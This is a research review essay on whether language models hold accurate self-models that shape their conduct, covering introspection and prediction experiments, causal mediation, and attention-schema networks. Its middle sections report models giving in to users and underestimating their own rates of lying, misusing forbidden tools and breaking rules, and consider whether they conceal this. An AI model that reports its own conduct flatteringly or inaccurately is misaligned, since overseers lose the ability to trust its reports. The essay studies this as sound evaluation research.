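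In another experiment, he showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote an arbitrary word such as "bread" into the model's reply himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally called it an accident. But if he had added the pattern for bread to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, it tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The visible text was the same every time, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

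The model was also wrong, because it had not chosen the word. A model can therefore have access to an internal state and still report its own conduct incorrectly. None of these experiments concerned dispositions, although Lindsey suggests extending them to preferences and behavioural tendencies.

### Rates across many situations

A compressed self-model should help an agent predict its behaviour across a range of situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in nine evaluations with twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning before the answer.

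One of the evaluations measures how often a model gives in to a user. The model answers 20 exam questions in each of 57 subjects, and whenever it is right, the user insists that a different answer is correct. The share of correct answers it abandons is its rate for that subject. For each subject, the researchers then describe this situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the measured rates, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship between the two. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0.

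Other evaluations measured lying under pressure, discrimination, the use of forbidden tools, and breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer. The researchers chose the wording of the questions using one part of the data and scored the predictions once on the rest. Of the 13 expected outcomes they had written down in advance, nine occurred, one partly occurred, and three did not.

A low correlation could result from noise in the measured rates. Suppose a model would give in 30% of the time in both history and chemistry. With 20 questions in each subject, it might give in 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, and even a model with perfect self-knowledge could not predict which would be higher. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect. They simulated repeated measurements from the observed rates, calculated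 the correlation between the repeats, and took its square root, so a correlation of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. They excluded cases where the repeats correlated below 0.5 or the model's behaviour never varied.

There must also be something about the particular model to predict. If every model finds law harder than geography, a model can rank the two correctly without knowing anything about itself. Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be its noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar define the self-specific share as

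$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 0.44, so the other models leave 44% of the reliable variation unexplained. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where even perfect self-knowledge would hardly have helped. It was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, but this figure is rough because the final test scored only seven situations for each model. The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, since some of the remaining variation may follow no pattern anyone could describe.

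The average correlations were as follows.

| What the question contained | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact items clearly helped, although the typical correlation was still only about 27% of its ceiling. Asking a model about itself did not help. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, but the result rules out any large advantage for asking about oneself. The average behaviour of the other models, which required no questions, did much better than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53.

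The researchers then compared each model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of the other models. Answers based on the exact items correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Access to records did not change this pattern. When a model saw its own measured rates in other situations, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, while a separate model that saw the same records reached 0.28. The separate model might have been better at interpreting records, so in a preliminary test Blandfort and Pawar had six models read their own and one another's records. The models did no better with their own records than with those of other models.

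Larger models didn't clearly do better either. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models'. The uncertainty runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

These results may still contain a little self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for what the other models' behaviour already predicted, the answers based on exact items still had a partial correlation of 0.12, mostly in the evaluations of discrimination and of giving in to users. This could reflect something specific to the model, or a skill at reading test items that the other models' average did not capture.

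The near-zero score for plain self-reports is also hard to interpret. All the models denied in every situation that they would misuse forbidden tools, so they scored 0. They might have no idea when they would do it, or they might have some idea and not admit it. Surveys can address this problem by asking people only how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones. This technique recovered nothing from the six smaller models. Rephrasing the question in slang produced a real signal for one model on one evaluation but did not work on the others. The results therefore suggest ignorance more than concealment, but Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate the two.

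### The flattering first person

The models' answers changed when they were asked about "you" instead of AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower when they were shown the exact items. They gave higher estimates for themselves on exam accuracy, where a high rate is creditable, so they weren't just lowering every estimate about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves less weight than the outcomes they had predicted beforehand.

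The wording may explain part of the shift. "Would you lie?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", whereas a question about AI agents in general invites an estimate of frequency. In a separate test of wording, which compared answers to the same item, the model gave exactly zero for itself and a higher figure for AI agents in 27% of pairs, and the reverse in 3%.

A flattering self-report can be more accurate than a model's estimate for AI agents in general. One evaluation offered the most exam points for an option that the model believed was wrong. Given only a description of the evaluation, models overestimated how often AI agents in general would take that option by 31 percentage points, but underestimated how often they would take it themselves by only 2. Across all the evaluations, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the bias without making individual estimates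 more accurate. Self-reports were 19 points too low on average and the general estimates 7 points too low, but the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for the general estimates.

### Training on a record that goes out of date

If models don't already have accurate self-models, perhaps developers could train them to. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. In training, a model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct response was its measured rate. In another version, the model had to say how far its rate differed from that of a typical language model, so general knowledge did not help.

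The training worked on new questions of a similar kind. The researchers measured each model's bias towards saying yes by comparing how often it endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering yes and when it meant answering no. After Llama was trained on differences from the typical model, its predictions of its own bias correlated with its newly measured bias at 0.84, up from 0.47. For DeepSeek's smaller model, the correlation rose from −0.12 to 0.58.

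The researchers had to measure the behaviour again because the training had changed it. Suppose a model answered yes to 83 out of 100 questions before training and learns to report 83, but the same training reduces its actual rate to 70. Its report then describes how it behaved before the training. Training it again on the new record might change its behaviour again. The process ends only if the model reaches a fixed point, where training on its current record no longer changes its behaviour. Google's Gemma nearly reached one in a single round, since its bias moved by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.27 for Llama.

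Fine-tuning can also make a model look more self-aware by making its behaviour more like that of other models. Gemma's self-reports about discrimination improved by 0.41 after training, but the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by 0.12. This leaves a gain of about 0.29 that was specific to Gemma. All four models kept some gain after this correction, though the gains did not extend consistently to the other evaluations.

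### How far the results conflict

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. It raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, and that of Qwen, a model from Alibaba, from 34.2% to 70.2%. Yet the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its rates across situations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19, and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.20. The findings about single answers and about rates are therefore compatible. But the findings about rates count against the broader claim in *Looking Inward* that models have privileged access to their "behavioral tendencies", if this means tendencies across many situations.

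Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a network computes its output whenever it processes a prompt, so training only has to connect this information to the report. But the rate at which it behaves a certain way across situations may not be represented anywhere in the network while it handles a single prompt. That rate exists in the weights only in the sense that the whole policy does. Training can then add a memorised association between a kind of question and a number, which fits the narrow gains they found. They have not looked inside the networks to check this hypothesis.

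A model shown the exact items could in principle simulate its response to each one and report the result, and the researchers would average these reports into a rate. Untrained models might fail because they don't simulate themselves without training, as the cross-prediction study also found. But training on single answers barely improved these predictions, raising the correlation from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama and from 0.23 to 0.24 for Qwen. The behaviour may have been too hard to simulate. A model needs more steps to predict whether it will abandon an answer after a user objects than to predict the second letter of a word, and some evaluations involved long interactions of which the model saw only the beginning.

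The experiments on trained-in traits and those on rates are less alike than they seem. "I am risk-seeking" is a claim about a model's overall level of risk-taking. The correlations measure whether a model can tell in which situations it takes *more* risk, which requires more detailed knowledge. The professor might know that he finishes fewer reviews than his colleagues without knowing which ones he will finish. Fine-tuning also gives a model one strong and fairly uniform tendency, which should be much easier to summarise than the mixture of tendencies that ordinary training produces.

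A very short self-model could therefore score 0 in these evaluations and still be correct. For example, a model whose entire self-model was "I rarely give in to users" would predict the same low rate for every subject, and that summary might be true. Whether or not it is true, the summary might also affect what the model does, which a correlation with behaviour can't show. However, the levels that models reported give little evidence that such summaries are accurate. Their estimates for misuse under pressure were 42 points too low on average, and for most behaviours a model's estimate for itself was close to the other models' estimates for themselves.

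## What it means for a self-model to cause conduct

Suppose the professor tells his editor that he won't finish a review, and then doesn't finish it. This could happen in at least three ways.

A reviewer may put off writing because he finds it dull. Over the years he has counted his unwritten reviews and concluded that he never finishes them, but he doesn't think about this when he decides how to spend his day. His self-model is then a readout, meaning that it describes his behaviour but doesn't cause it.

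Or perhaps a harsh supervisor once tore up his drafts and told him he would never finish anything. He came to believe the remark, and the torn drafts left him with a dread of writing. Only the dread stops him from writing, so his self-model and his conduct share a cause, but the self-model doesn't cause the conduct.

In another case, the supervisor made the remark but never touched the drafts. The professor believed the remark, and because he expects to fail, he never sets aside a week for a review. Here his self-model is a mediator, because the remark affects his conduct through it.

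The editor could compare his predictions with his record for years and find the same agreement whichever explanation is true. To find out which one is true, she has to change something.

| What she changes | Readout | Shared cause | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| His belief about himself | Conduct stays the same | Conduct stays the same | Conduct changes |
| His conduct, by some other route, such as paying him | Belief changes | Belief stays the same | Belief stays the same |

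The bottom row rests on the assumption that the professor learns from his record only in the readout story. A real person would eventually notice that he had started finishing reviews. The professor's expectation can also affect whether he finishes a review, and the result can then affect what he expects next time. The editor therefore has to look at his conduct soon after she changes his belief.

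The editor also has to change the professor's policy, because writing one review for him would leave his tendency unchanged. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues show this difference in causal diagrams by giving the rule behind each variable its own node. In their example, Mr Jones runs his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If somebody replaces the grass with a type that needs less water before he settles his watering policy, he can adapt the policy, but he can't adapt it to a replacement made afterwards. Similarly, if the professor finds out that the editor planted his new confidence, he may discount it, and she will be measuring his response to her meddling.

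Language models' self-descriptions sometimes agree with their behaviour in ways that fit all three structures. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became harmful after fine-tuning and less harmful after further training. Their self-descriptions followed the same pattern, although the models saw no examples of their behaviour when they answered. This suggests that the models represent their own tendencies, but it doesn't show that the representations affect anything. The same pattern would appear if each round of training changed the behaviour and the self-description separately.

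### Dividing an effect between two routes

A self-model can be a mediator and still account for only part of what training does. Suppose a course on writing habits raises the professor's finishing rate from 0.40 to 0.60 and also improves his opinion of himself. Let Y(t, m) be his finishing rate when t says whether he has taken the course (0 for no, 1 for yes) and m is his self-model, old or new. The total effect of the course is

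$$Y(1,\text{new})-Y(0,\text{old})=0.60-0.40=0.20$$

Now suppose that somebody restores his old self-model after the course, and his finishing rate falls to 0.45. The direct effect is what the course does while his self-model stays as it was:

$$Y(1,\text{old})-Y(0,\text{old})=0.45-0.40=0.05$$

The indirect effect is what the change in his self-model adds once he has taken the course:

$$Y(1,\text{new})-Y(1,\text{old})=0.60-0.45=0.15$$

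So 0.15 of the 0.20 runs through the self-model, if the two routes do not interact. We can check this by giving the new self-model to a professor who hasn't taken the course. If his rate rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the self-model adds 0.15 with or without the course. If it rises only to 0.48, the self-model adds 0.08 by itself, the course adds 0.05 by itself, and the other 0.07 requires both. This could happen if confidence mainly helps people who have learned to plan a week. In that case, no single figure is correct for how much of the effect runs through the self-model.

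The calculation also assumes that the restored self-model is the one he would have had without the course, and that restoring it leaves everything else he learned in place. An experimenter can come close to this with a network by saving its old activations and putting them back. Nobody can do that with a person, so psychologists usually estimate Y(1, old) by comparing people whose self-models happen to differ. This requires further assumptions:

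1. Nothing unmeasured affects both who takes the course and what they later believe about themselves or do.
2. Nothing unmeasured affects both their self-models and their conduct.
3. The course doesn't change some other thing that affects both their self-models and their conduct.

Assigning people to the course at random justifies the first assumption but not the others. Professors with little teaching may finish more reviews and also think better of themselves, in which case we would mistake the effect of free time for an effect of their self-models. The course might also cheer people up, which could make them both more confident and more productive.

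### Information that affects nothing

Something similar to the readout story happens inside language models. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how Llama 70B represents its own uncertainty. Entropy, measured in units called nats, is how spread out a model's predictions for the next word are. It is zero if the model is certain and about 0.69 nats if it gives two words a 50% chance each. They grouped the network's activations by the entropy of the prediction it was about to make, then averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so someone examining the activations could tell the entropy of the coming prediction.

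They then steered the activations towards 20 points along this curve, with target entropies spanning 0.93 nats. If the network used this information to set its output, the output's entropy should have moved by about as much. It moved by only 0.04 nats in conversations and 0.06 nats on web text.

The network also carries a signal for surprise, which is how unlikely its previous prediction made the latest word. Steering towards higher surprise made the model's next prediction less certain, and steering towards lower surprise made it more certain. The change in certainty roughly matched the change in the target. So the surprise signal affects the output, while the entropy signal seems to reflect the prediction's uncertainty without affecting it. But the two tests steered different ranges of layers by different amounts, and a network may hold the same information in several places, so the failed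 steering doesn't prove that the network makes no use of information about entropy. Neither signal is a self-model, because both concern the present moment rather than a tendency.

In the same experiments, the researchers asked the model to think of a food and started its answer with a few words about haggis. The model had written these words itself when asked to describe haggis, but its later predictions were less certain when the words followed the request to think of a food. When the researchers told the model that they might have supplied its opening, it could also report that they had. The uncertainty and the report seem to share a cause, although it would be natural to suppose that the model noticed its own uncertainty and reported that.

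Researchers waited until the model had finished its answer, then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request about haggis, which fitted the opening they had supplied. The model then stopped reporting that the opening was theirs. When they split the effect of the replacement into two parts, the part along the entropy and surprise patterns left the report unchanged, and the remainder completely reversed it. An unplanned opening therefore seems to affect the model's uncertainty by one route and its report by another, so the report agrees with the change in behaviour although neither causes the other.

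Models can also fail to use what they represent about the world. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, fetch a key and open a door in a small grid of cells. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into the wall. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a classifier could tell from its activations, with 100% accuracy, whether it was carrying the key. After the reasoning, the classifier's accuracy fell to 89.5%. Yet the model's actions fitted its apparent beliefs better after reasoning. The average value it lost by not taking the action those beliefs favoured fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

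When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed that reasoning. Editing its activations gave them little control over its choice. A self-model found by decoding activations may therefore have little influence on what the agent chooses, even if it is easy to decode.

### Accuracy and influence

Even a perfect score on the prediction tests in the last section would therefore not show that a self-model does anything.

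A self-model can influence conduct without being accurate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions were written as if by a person who felt incapable for some models and capable for others. Both versions then answered about the same number of factual questions correctly. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. If the training did instil a belief in the "incapable" version that it lacked ability, that belief was wrong about these questions but still changed how it responded to them.

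A self-model's influence on conduct can also make the self-model accurate or inaccurate. At his high fixed point, the professor is right that he will finish 89% of his reviews, but only because he expects to. Someone who believes he forgets appointments may therefore write them all down and never miss one, which makes his belief false.

### Four requirements on the evidence

To show that a self-model causes conduct, an experiment should meet four requirements:

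1. The experimenter changes the self-model and nothing else.
2. Conduct shifts in the direction of the new content.
3. The shift is specific to that content.
4. The shift appears where nobody asks for a self-report.

An editor might tell a professor that he is a reliable reviewer and also send him a very short book to review. If he finishes the review, it may be because the book was short, not because he now sees himself as reliable. A test of whether a self-model causes conduct therefore has to change only the self-model. Fine-tuning a language model rarely does this, because it alters weights that the network uses for many purposes. A control that makes the same incidental changes partly addresses the problem. Wu and colleagues also trained models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events, and those models did not show the same shifts. Removing a separate, built-in self-model from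 a small network is a more direct test.

The direction of the effect matters because a message can change behaviour regardless of its content. The professor might finish more reviews whether the editor tells him he is 89% likely to finish or 11% likely, because either message reminds him that a review is due. An experimenter therefore needs to test messages with opposite content.

But requiring conduct always to come to resemble the self-model's content would be too strict. The careless professor starts late when he feels sure of finishing, so greater confidence makes him less likely to finish. His self-model clearly affects his conduct, though in the opposite direction. It seems better to require the experimenter to predict the direction of the change beforehand, based on an account of how the agent uses its self-model. If any change counted as success, so would changes caused by damaging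 the agent.

If a self-model mainly changes the behaviour it describes, a general effect such as a good mood can't explain the change. An editor who praises a professor's reviewing may simply put him in a good mood, so that he finishes more reviews but also answers more emails and marks more essays. To test for this, she could tell a similar professor that he is good at answering emails, and see whether each man improves most at the task she mentioned. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* made a similar comparison. Models learned to call a particular thing "I" in training that contained no preferences or intentions, and were then tested on whether they resisted losing that thing more than they resisted losing other things.

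Finally, the professor might start describing himself as reliable in every interview but finish no more reviews than before. A questionnaire would still record a large and specific shift in the right direction, so the experimenter has to measure the reviews themselves. Asking him about himself may also change what he does. *Walking the walk*, a study of pledges to vote, discusses the idea that people become more likely to vote after explicitly predicting that they will, though it describes the recent evidence as mixed. If the idea is right, an interview could change his conduct in a way that the self-model alone would not have.

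### Being a voter

*Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known attempt to change people's conduct through their self-conception. Before an election, people took one of two versions of a short survey that differed only slightly in wording. One version asked, for example, how important it was to them "to be a voter", and the other asked how important it was "to vote". The theory was that a noun describes a lasting part of who someone is, so people would vote to claim that identity.

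In the first experiment, with 34 people, those who read the noun expressed more interest in registering than the rest, at 4.4 on a five-point scale compared with 3.4. In the next two, the researchers checked official voting records and found that the noun had raised turnout by 14 and 11 percentage points.

*Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison by telephone with a much larger sample and found no benefit. Three of the original researchers objected that the wording should matter only in a prominent, competitive election, and that the primaries in the new study were neither. *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020) tested the wording online the day before the 2016 presidential election, using an analysis fixed in advance, and also found no benefit.

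| Election | People compared | Turnout with "voter" | Turnout with "vote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2008 (California) | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| Governor, 2009 (New Jersey) | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |
| Primaries, 2014 (three states) | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| President, 2016 (seven states) | 1,678 | 75.9% | 78.5% |

The Californian result rests on very few people. If the two groups were equal in size, the percentages correspond to 42 voters out of 44 and 36 out of 44. In the 2014 study, the 95% confidence interval for the noun's effect on turnout ran from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. These people could be persuaded to vote, since a short reminder that many citizens would vote raised turnout by 2.1 points compared with a call about grocery shopping. In 2016, turnout was 77.8% among people who had only answered questions about shopping, so neither wording seems to have helped.

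The original effect was probably a false positive, or at best depends on conditions that nobody has identified. But this doesn't show that thinking of oneself as a voter has no effect on voting. As Gerber and colleagues note, the 2011 experiments never directly tested whether the noun made voting matter more to people's identity. The wording may have been too weak to change anyone's self-model, in which case the experiments didn't test whether self-models affect voting.

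The 2014 study also shows why self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring conduct. People who heard the noun gave more favourable answers about voting on seven of the ten survey questions, but they were no more likely to vote. A researcher who used only the survey would have wrongly reported that the noun worked.

### Explaining one's own acts

People also describe themselves after they act. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. In one study, summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by compared articles of clothing laid out in a row in random order. They chose the rightmost article far more often than chance would predict. They gave other reasons for their choices without mentioning position, and almost everyone denied its influence when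 asked directly.

An explanation that someone invents after making a choice can't have caused that choice, but it could affect the next one. A shopper who decides that she must have liked the fine knit may look for fine knits in future, and her false explanation of one purchase would then help cause the next.

The study also provides less evidence about self-models than it may seem to. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of it misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. Even if that argument fails, asking why someone made a choice is different from asking what they tend to choose. The shopper might be wrong about why she made one purchase and still know which brand she usually buys.

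Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, proposed in 1965, describes how conduct affects self-models. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, people learn about their attitudes and emotions partly by observing their own behaviour and its circumstances. When their internal cues are weak, they rely more on these observations, much as an outsider would. On this theory, the professor looks at his unwritten reviews and concludes that he doesn't care for reviewing. This self-model starts as a readout, but it also becomes a mediator if it makes him put even less effort into the next review.

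Cognitive dissonance theory, a rival to Bem's self-perception theory, holds that people who act against their attitudes feel uncomfortable and change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. Both theories predict that attitudes will move towards conduct, but they differ on how reminding people of their original attitude will affect that change (Greenwald, 1975). Dissonance theory predicts more change, because the conflict becomes more noticeable. Self-perception theory predicts less, because people now have a clear internal cue and don't need to infer their attitude from what they did.

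### Beliefs, instructions, roles and goals

An experiment could meet all four requirements and still have changed something other than a belief. Suppose a hypnotist tells the professor, "You leave reviews with long deadlines unfinished", and he then finishes fewer of them. He may now believe this about himself, or he may have taken the sentence as an instruction, a part to play, or a goal.

These possibilities are easier to tell apart when the tendency is unwelcome, because a person who believes he has a weakness can plan around it. If the professor believes that he leaves such reviews unfinished, he may decline them or ask for an earlier deadline, and he will welcome a colleague's offer to keep him on schedule. If his goal is to leave them unfinished, perhaps because the books are by a rival, he will accept them to keep them from other reviewers and will avoid the helpful colleague. If he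 is following a hypnotist's instruction, he will stop leaving reviews unfinished when the hypnotist withdraws it, whatever his record shows. If he is playing a role, he will behave as the character would until the performance ends, while privately expecting to finish his reviews as usual.

Evidence also distinguishes the belief from the instruction and the goal. If the professor finishes ten long reviews in a row, he should give up the belief. Those reviews can't refute the instruction, because it isn't a claim, and he could keep the goal despite ten failures. He might also hold both the belief and the goal, so a single test may not be enough.

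These distinctions are hard to draw in language models because one sentence in a prompt can serve all four purposes. Wu and colleagues trained their models with a prompt that described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, which sounds like a role. When they removed that prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, between 44% and 88% of the shift in the models' questionnaire answers remained. This counts against a role tied to the training prompt, but the models could still be playing a broader character in many settings. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, and they use "belief" only for a pattern of responses. Training also changed the models' judgements about other people by similar amounts, so the models may have learned an outlook on people in general and applied it to themselves as well.

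## Networks with a built-in self-model that can be removed

In a small artificial network, a designer can make the self-model a separate part and then delete it, scramble it or disconnect it. Much of the work on such networks began as a test of the argument that agents need self-models to control themselves.

### The good-regulator argument

1. Anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.
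2. An agent has to control its own attention and, more broadly, its own conduct.
3. So an agent that does this well must contain a model of its own attention and conduct.

The first premise rests on a theorem from *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby proved that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

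Suppose a room can start out cold, mild or hot, and a regulator can heat it, leave it alone or cool it. The regulator does its job perfectly if the room always ends up at 20 degrees. Now suppose it has two identical heaters. A regulator that picked between them at random would keep the temperature just as steady, but one that always used the same heater would be simpler. The simplest regulator that always achieves 20 degrees therefore has exactly one response to each state of the room. In the theorem, "model" means only this matching of responses to states.

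In the terms used here, the matching is a policy. The theorem shows that the regulator *is* a model of the room in this weak sense, whereas the first premise requires it to *contain* a model. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) cites Conant and Ashby for the claim that a good controller contains a model of what it controls. A thermostat satisfies the theorem but contains nothing it could use to predict the room's behaviour or its own. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the thermostat to argue against taking the theorem as evidence that machines are conscious. It accepts that a regulator needs a model, but denies that the theorem requires the model to be an active structure that anticipates events.

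The theorem also covers only the best and simplest regulators, so a merely adequate one may have no model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a broader theorem in which an outside observer interprets the system as holding and updating beliefs. Their theorem accounts for these apparent counterexamples because it allows the model to be trivial and treats it as something the observer attributes to the system.

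The argument that an agent must model itself to control itself has a further problem. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* draws the corollary that the living brain must form models of its *environment*. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, too, the model is of the environment, even when the system is regulating its own internal state. A defender of the argument could treat one part of the agent as the regulator and the agent's attention as part of that regulator's environment. The whole agent would then contain a model of itself, but possibly only in the sense that a thermostat is a model of a room.

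The theorem therefore leaves it open whether agents need self-models. Experiments can still show whether a self-model helps.

### Catching a ball in a noisy grid

Attention is the process by which signals compete for the brain's limited computing resources. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls attention better if it has a simplified model of that process. They call this model an attention schema, after the body schema, which is the brain's model of the body. *Illusionism Big and Small* explains that the brain needs a model of the arm to control it, and may need a model of attention because attention also moves around and, in its own way, grasps things. The theory also holds that the contents of the attention schema lead the brain to conclude that it has subjective experience, but the network experiments test only the claim about control.

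Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained an agent to catch a ball with a paddle. The ball is a single black pixel falling through a small grid. At each step, every pixel outside a small window has a 50% chance of turning black, which hides the ball unless it is inside the window. The window stands for the agent's attention, and the agent moves both it and the paddle. Some agents also had an attention schema, a second display that always showed the window's position and size. The schema greatly improved performance, and the paper reports that removing it before training impaired learning.

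Since the designers had fixed what the schema contained, this experiment could not show whether an agent would form one for itself. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave its agent a second grid containing a black square that the agent could move separately from the window. The square began each trial at the window's position but was not tied to it afterwards. The agent gained half a point for each step with the ball inside the window and lost half a point for each step with it outside. It gained two points for catching the ball and lost two for missing it. The results over 2,000 new trials, converted from points into percentages, were as follows.

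| The second grid | Steps with the ball in the window | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Square moved by the trained agent | 97% | 93% |
| Square moved at random after training | 62% | 49% |
| Square removed after training | 40% | 28% |
| No square during training | 45% | 29% |
| Square fixed to the window | 97% | 94% |

Removing something the agent has always had may disrupt the agent for reasons unrelated to what that thing represents. Piefke and colleagues therefore consider the random square a better control. It also keeps the network the same size, so the fall from 93% to 49% can't be due to a smaller network.

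To find out whether the square represented attention, the researchers trained a separate network to locate the centre of the window among 64 possible positions. It was right 60% of the time when it saw only the main display, and 81% when it also saw the square. With the square alone it was right 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random but still started in the right place and moved down at the same speed. The trained agent used the square as a rough hint, without keeping it exactly on the window, and caught almost as many balls as an agent with a perfect copy.

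The schema mattered most at intermediate noise levels. When every pixel outside the window was black, the agent could see where it was attending because the window was the only clear patch on the display. The schema was then close to being a readout, since the square still carried information about the window but moving the square at random made little difference.

These results rest on one trained agent for each level of noise. The trained agent kept the ball inside its window almost all the time, so the square that marked the window also marked the ball. Moving the square at random might therefore have hurt the agent's performance because it lost track of the ball, rather than of its own attention.

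### Predicting attention and changing it

Liu and colleagues compared five network designs that use attention. One had attention alone. Three added a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and placed it before attention, after it, or alongside it. In the fifth, the recurrent network served as an attention schema. It learned to predict attention's output and could switch off individual attention scores, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input counts.

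The agents worked in teams. In one task, the team lost points for every wandering ghost that any agent could see. In the other, two agents had to clean a maze as quickly as possible. The version with the attention schema did best in both, but Liu and colleagues describe its advantage as "marginal" and their results as preliminary. They trained each version ten times on the ghost task. Four of the versions used the same design of recurrent network, so having a recurrent network can't explain why the version with the schema beat the other three. The version with attention alone was smaller.

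They also varied the schema. One variant was a readout that predicted attention but could not alter anything, and it was not among the best. Of the two best variants, one switched attention scores off and the other passed the predicted attention to the part of the network that chose actions. In both, the self-model affected what the agent did. But influence alone was not enough, because two other variants that let the recurrent network block actions or filter attention's output did less well.

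Farrell and colleagues adapted this design to test whether agents that model their own attention understand each other better. They trained networks to classify pictures and recorded the attention scores of one, the "sender". Another, the "receiver", then had to tell real records of those scores from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without |
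|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The sender's schema made much more difference than the receiver's. To check whether the schema networks learned better just because they had more parts, the researchers retrained both kinds of network on a second set of pictures. They found no significant difference, so a general benefit from added size is unlikely.

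This control doesn't show that *predicting* attention was responsible. The schema also switched off some of the sender's attention scores, and the records included the resulting zeros. Those zeros could make real records easier to tell from scrambled ones even if the sender had learned nothing about itself. Testing a network with the same switches but no training in self-prediction would separate the two explanations. The same question arises for small networks that become simpler when they learn to predict themselves.

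In a third experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. Each chose pixels without seeing its partner's current choice, and both lost reward when their choices overlapped. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour larger areas, while its partner continued to choose small ones. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made the partner easier to predict. If so, a self-model can benefit an agent by helping others coordinate with it.

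### A network that experiments on its own parts

The attention experiments compare agents that trained under different conditions or lost part of their input. Michał Tomaszewski's *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* makes a cleaner comparison between an agent using its self-model and the same agent ignoring that self-model.

He built a network of 24 components whose roles he knew but the learning system did not. Some were critical, some had a backup, some worked only in pairs, and some hardly mattered. The system switched components off and measured the damage, defined as the average squared change in the network's output divided by the output's normal variance. If C(i) is the damage from switching off component i, and C(i, j) the damage from switching off i and j together, their interaction is

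$$J(i,j)=C(i,j)-C(i)-C(j)$$

Suppose two components back each other up, so that losing either one does damage of 0.01 but losing both does damage of 0.40. Adding the separate effects would predict damage of only 0.02, so the interaction is 0.38. If two components work only as a pair, the interaction is negative, because losing the second does no further harm once the first is gone.

The system tested all 24 components singly and 56 of the 276 possible pairs. It then fitted a self-model that predicted the damage from pairs it had not tested. As a control, Tomaszewski fitted an identical model to data in which he had shuffled the results among the 56 pairs. The average error was 0.014 with the unshuffled data and 0.074 with the shuffled data, and it was lower with the unshuffled data in all 30 runs. The self-model had therefore learned the effects of particular pairs, as well as the general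 range of results. Testing more pairs also reduced the error, which fell from 0.034 after four pairs to 0.015 after 56 in a separate set of 30 runs.

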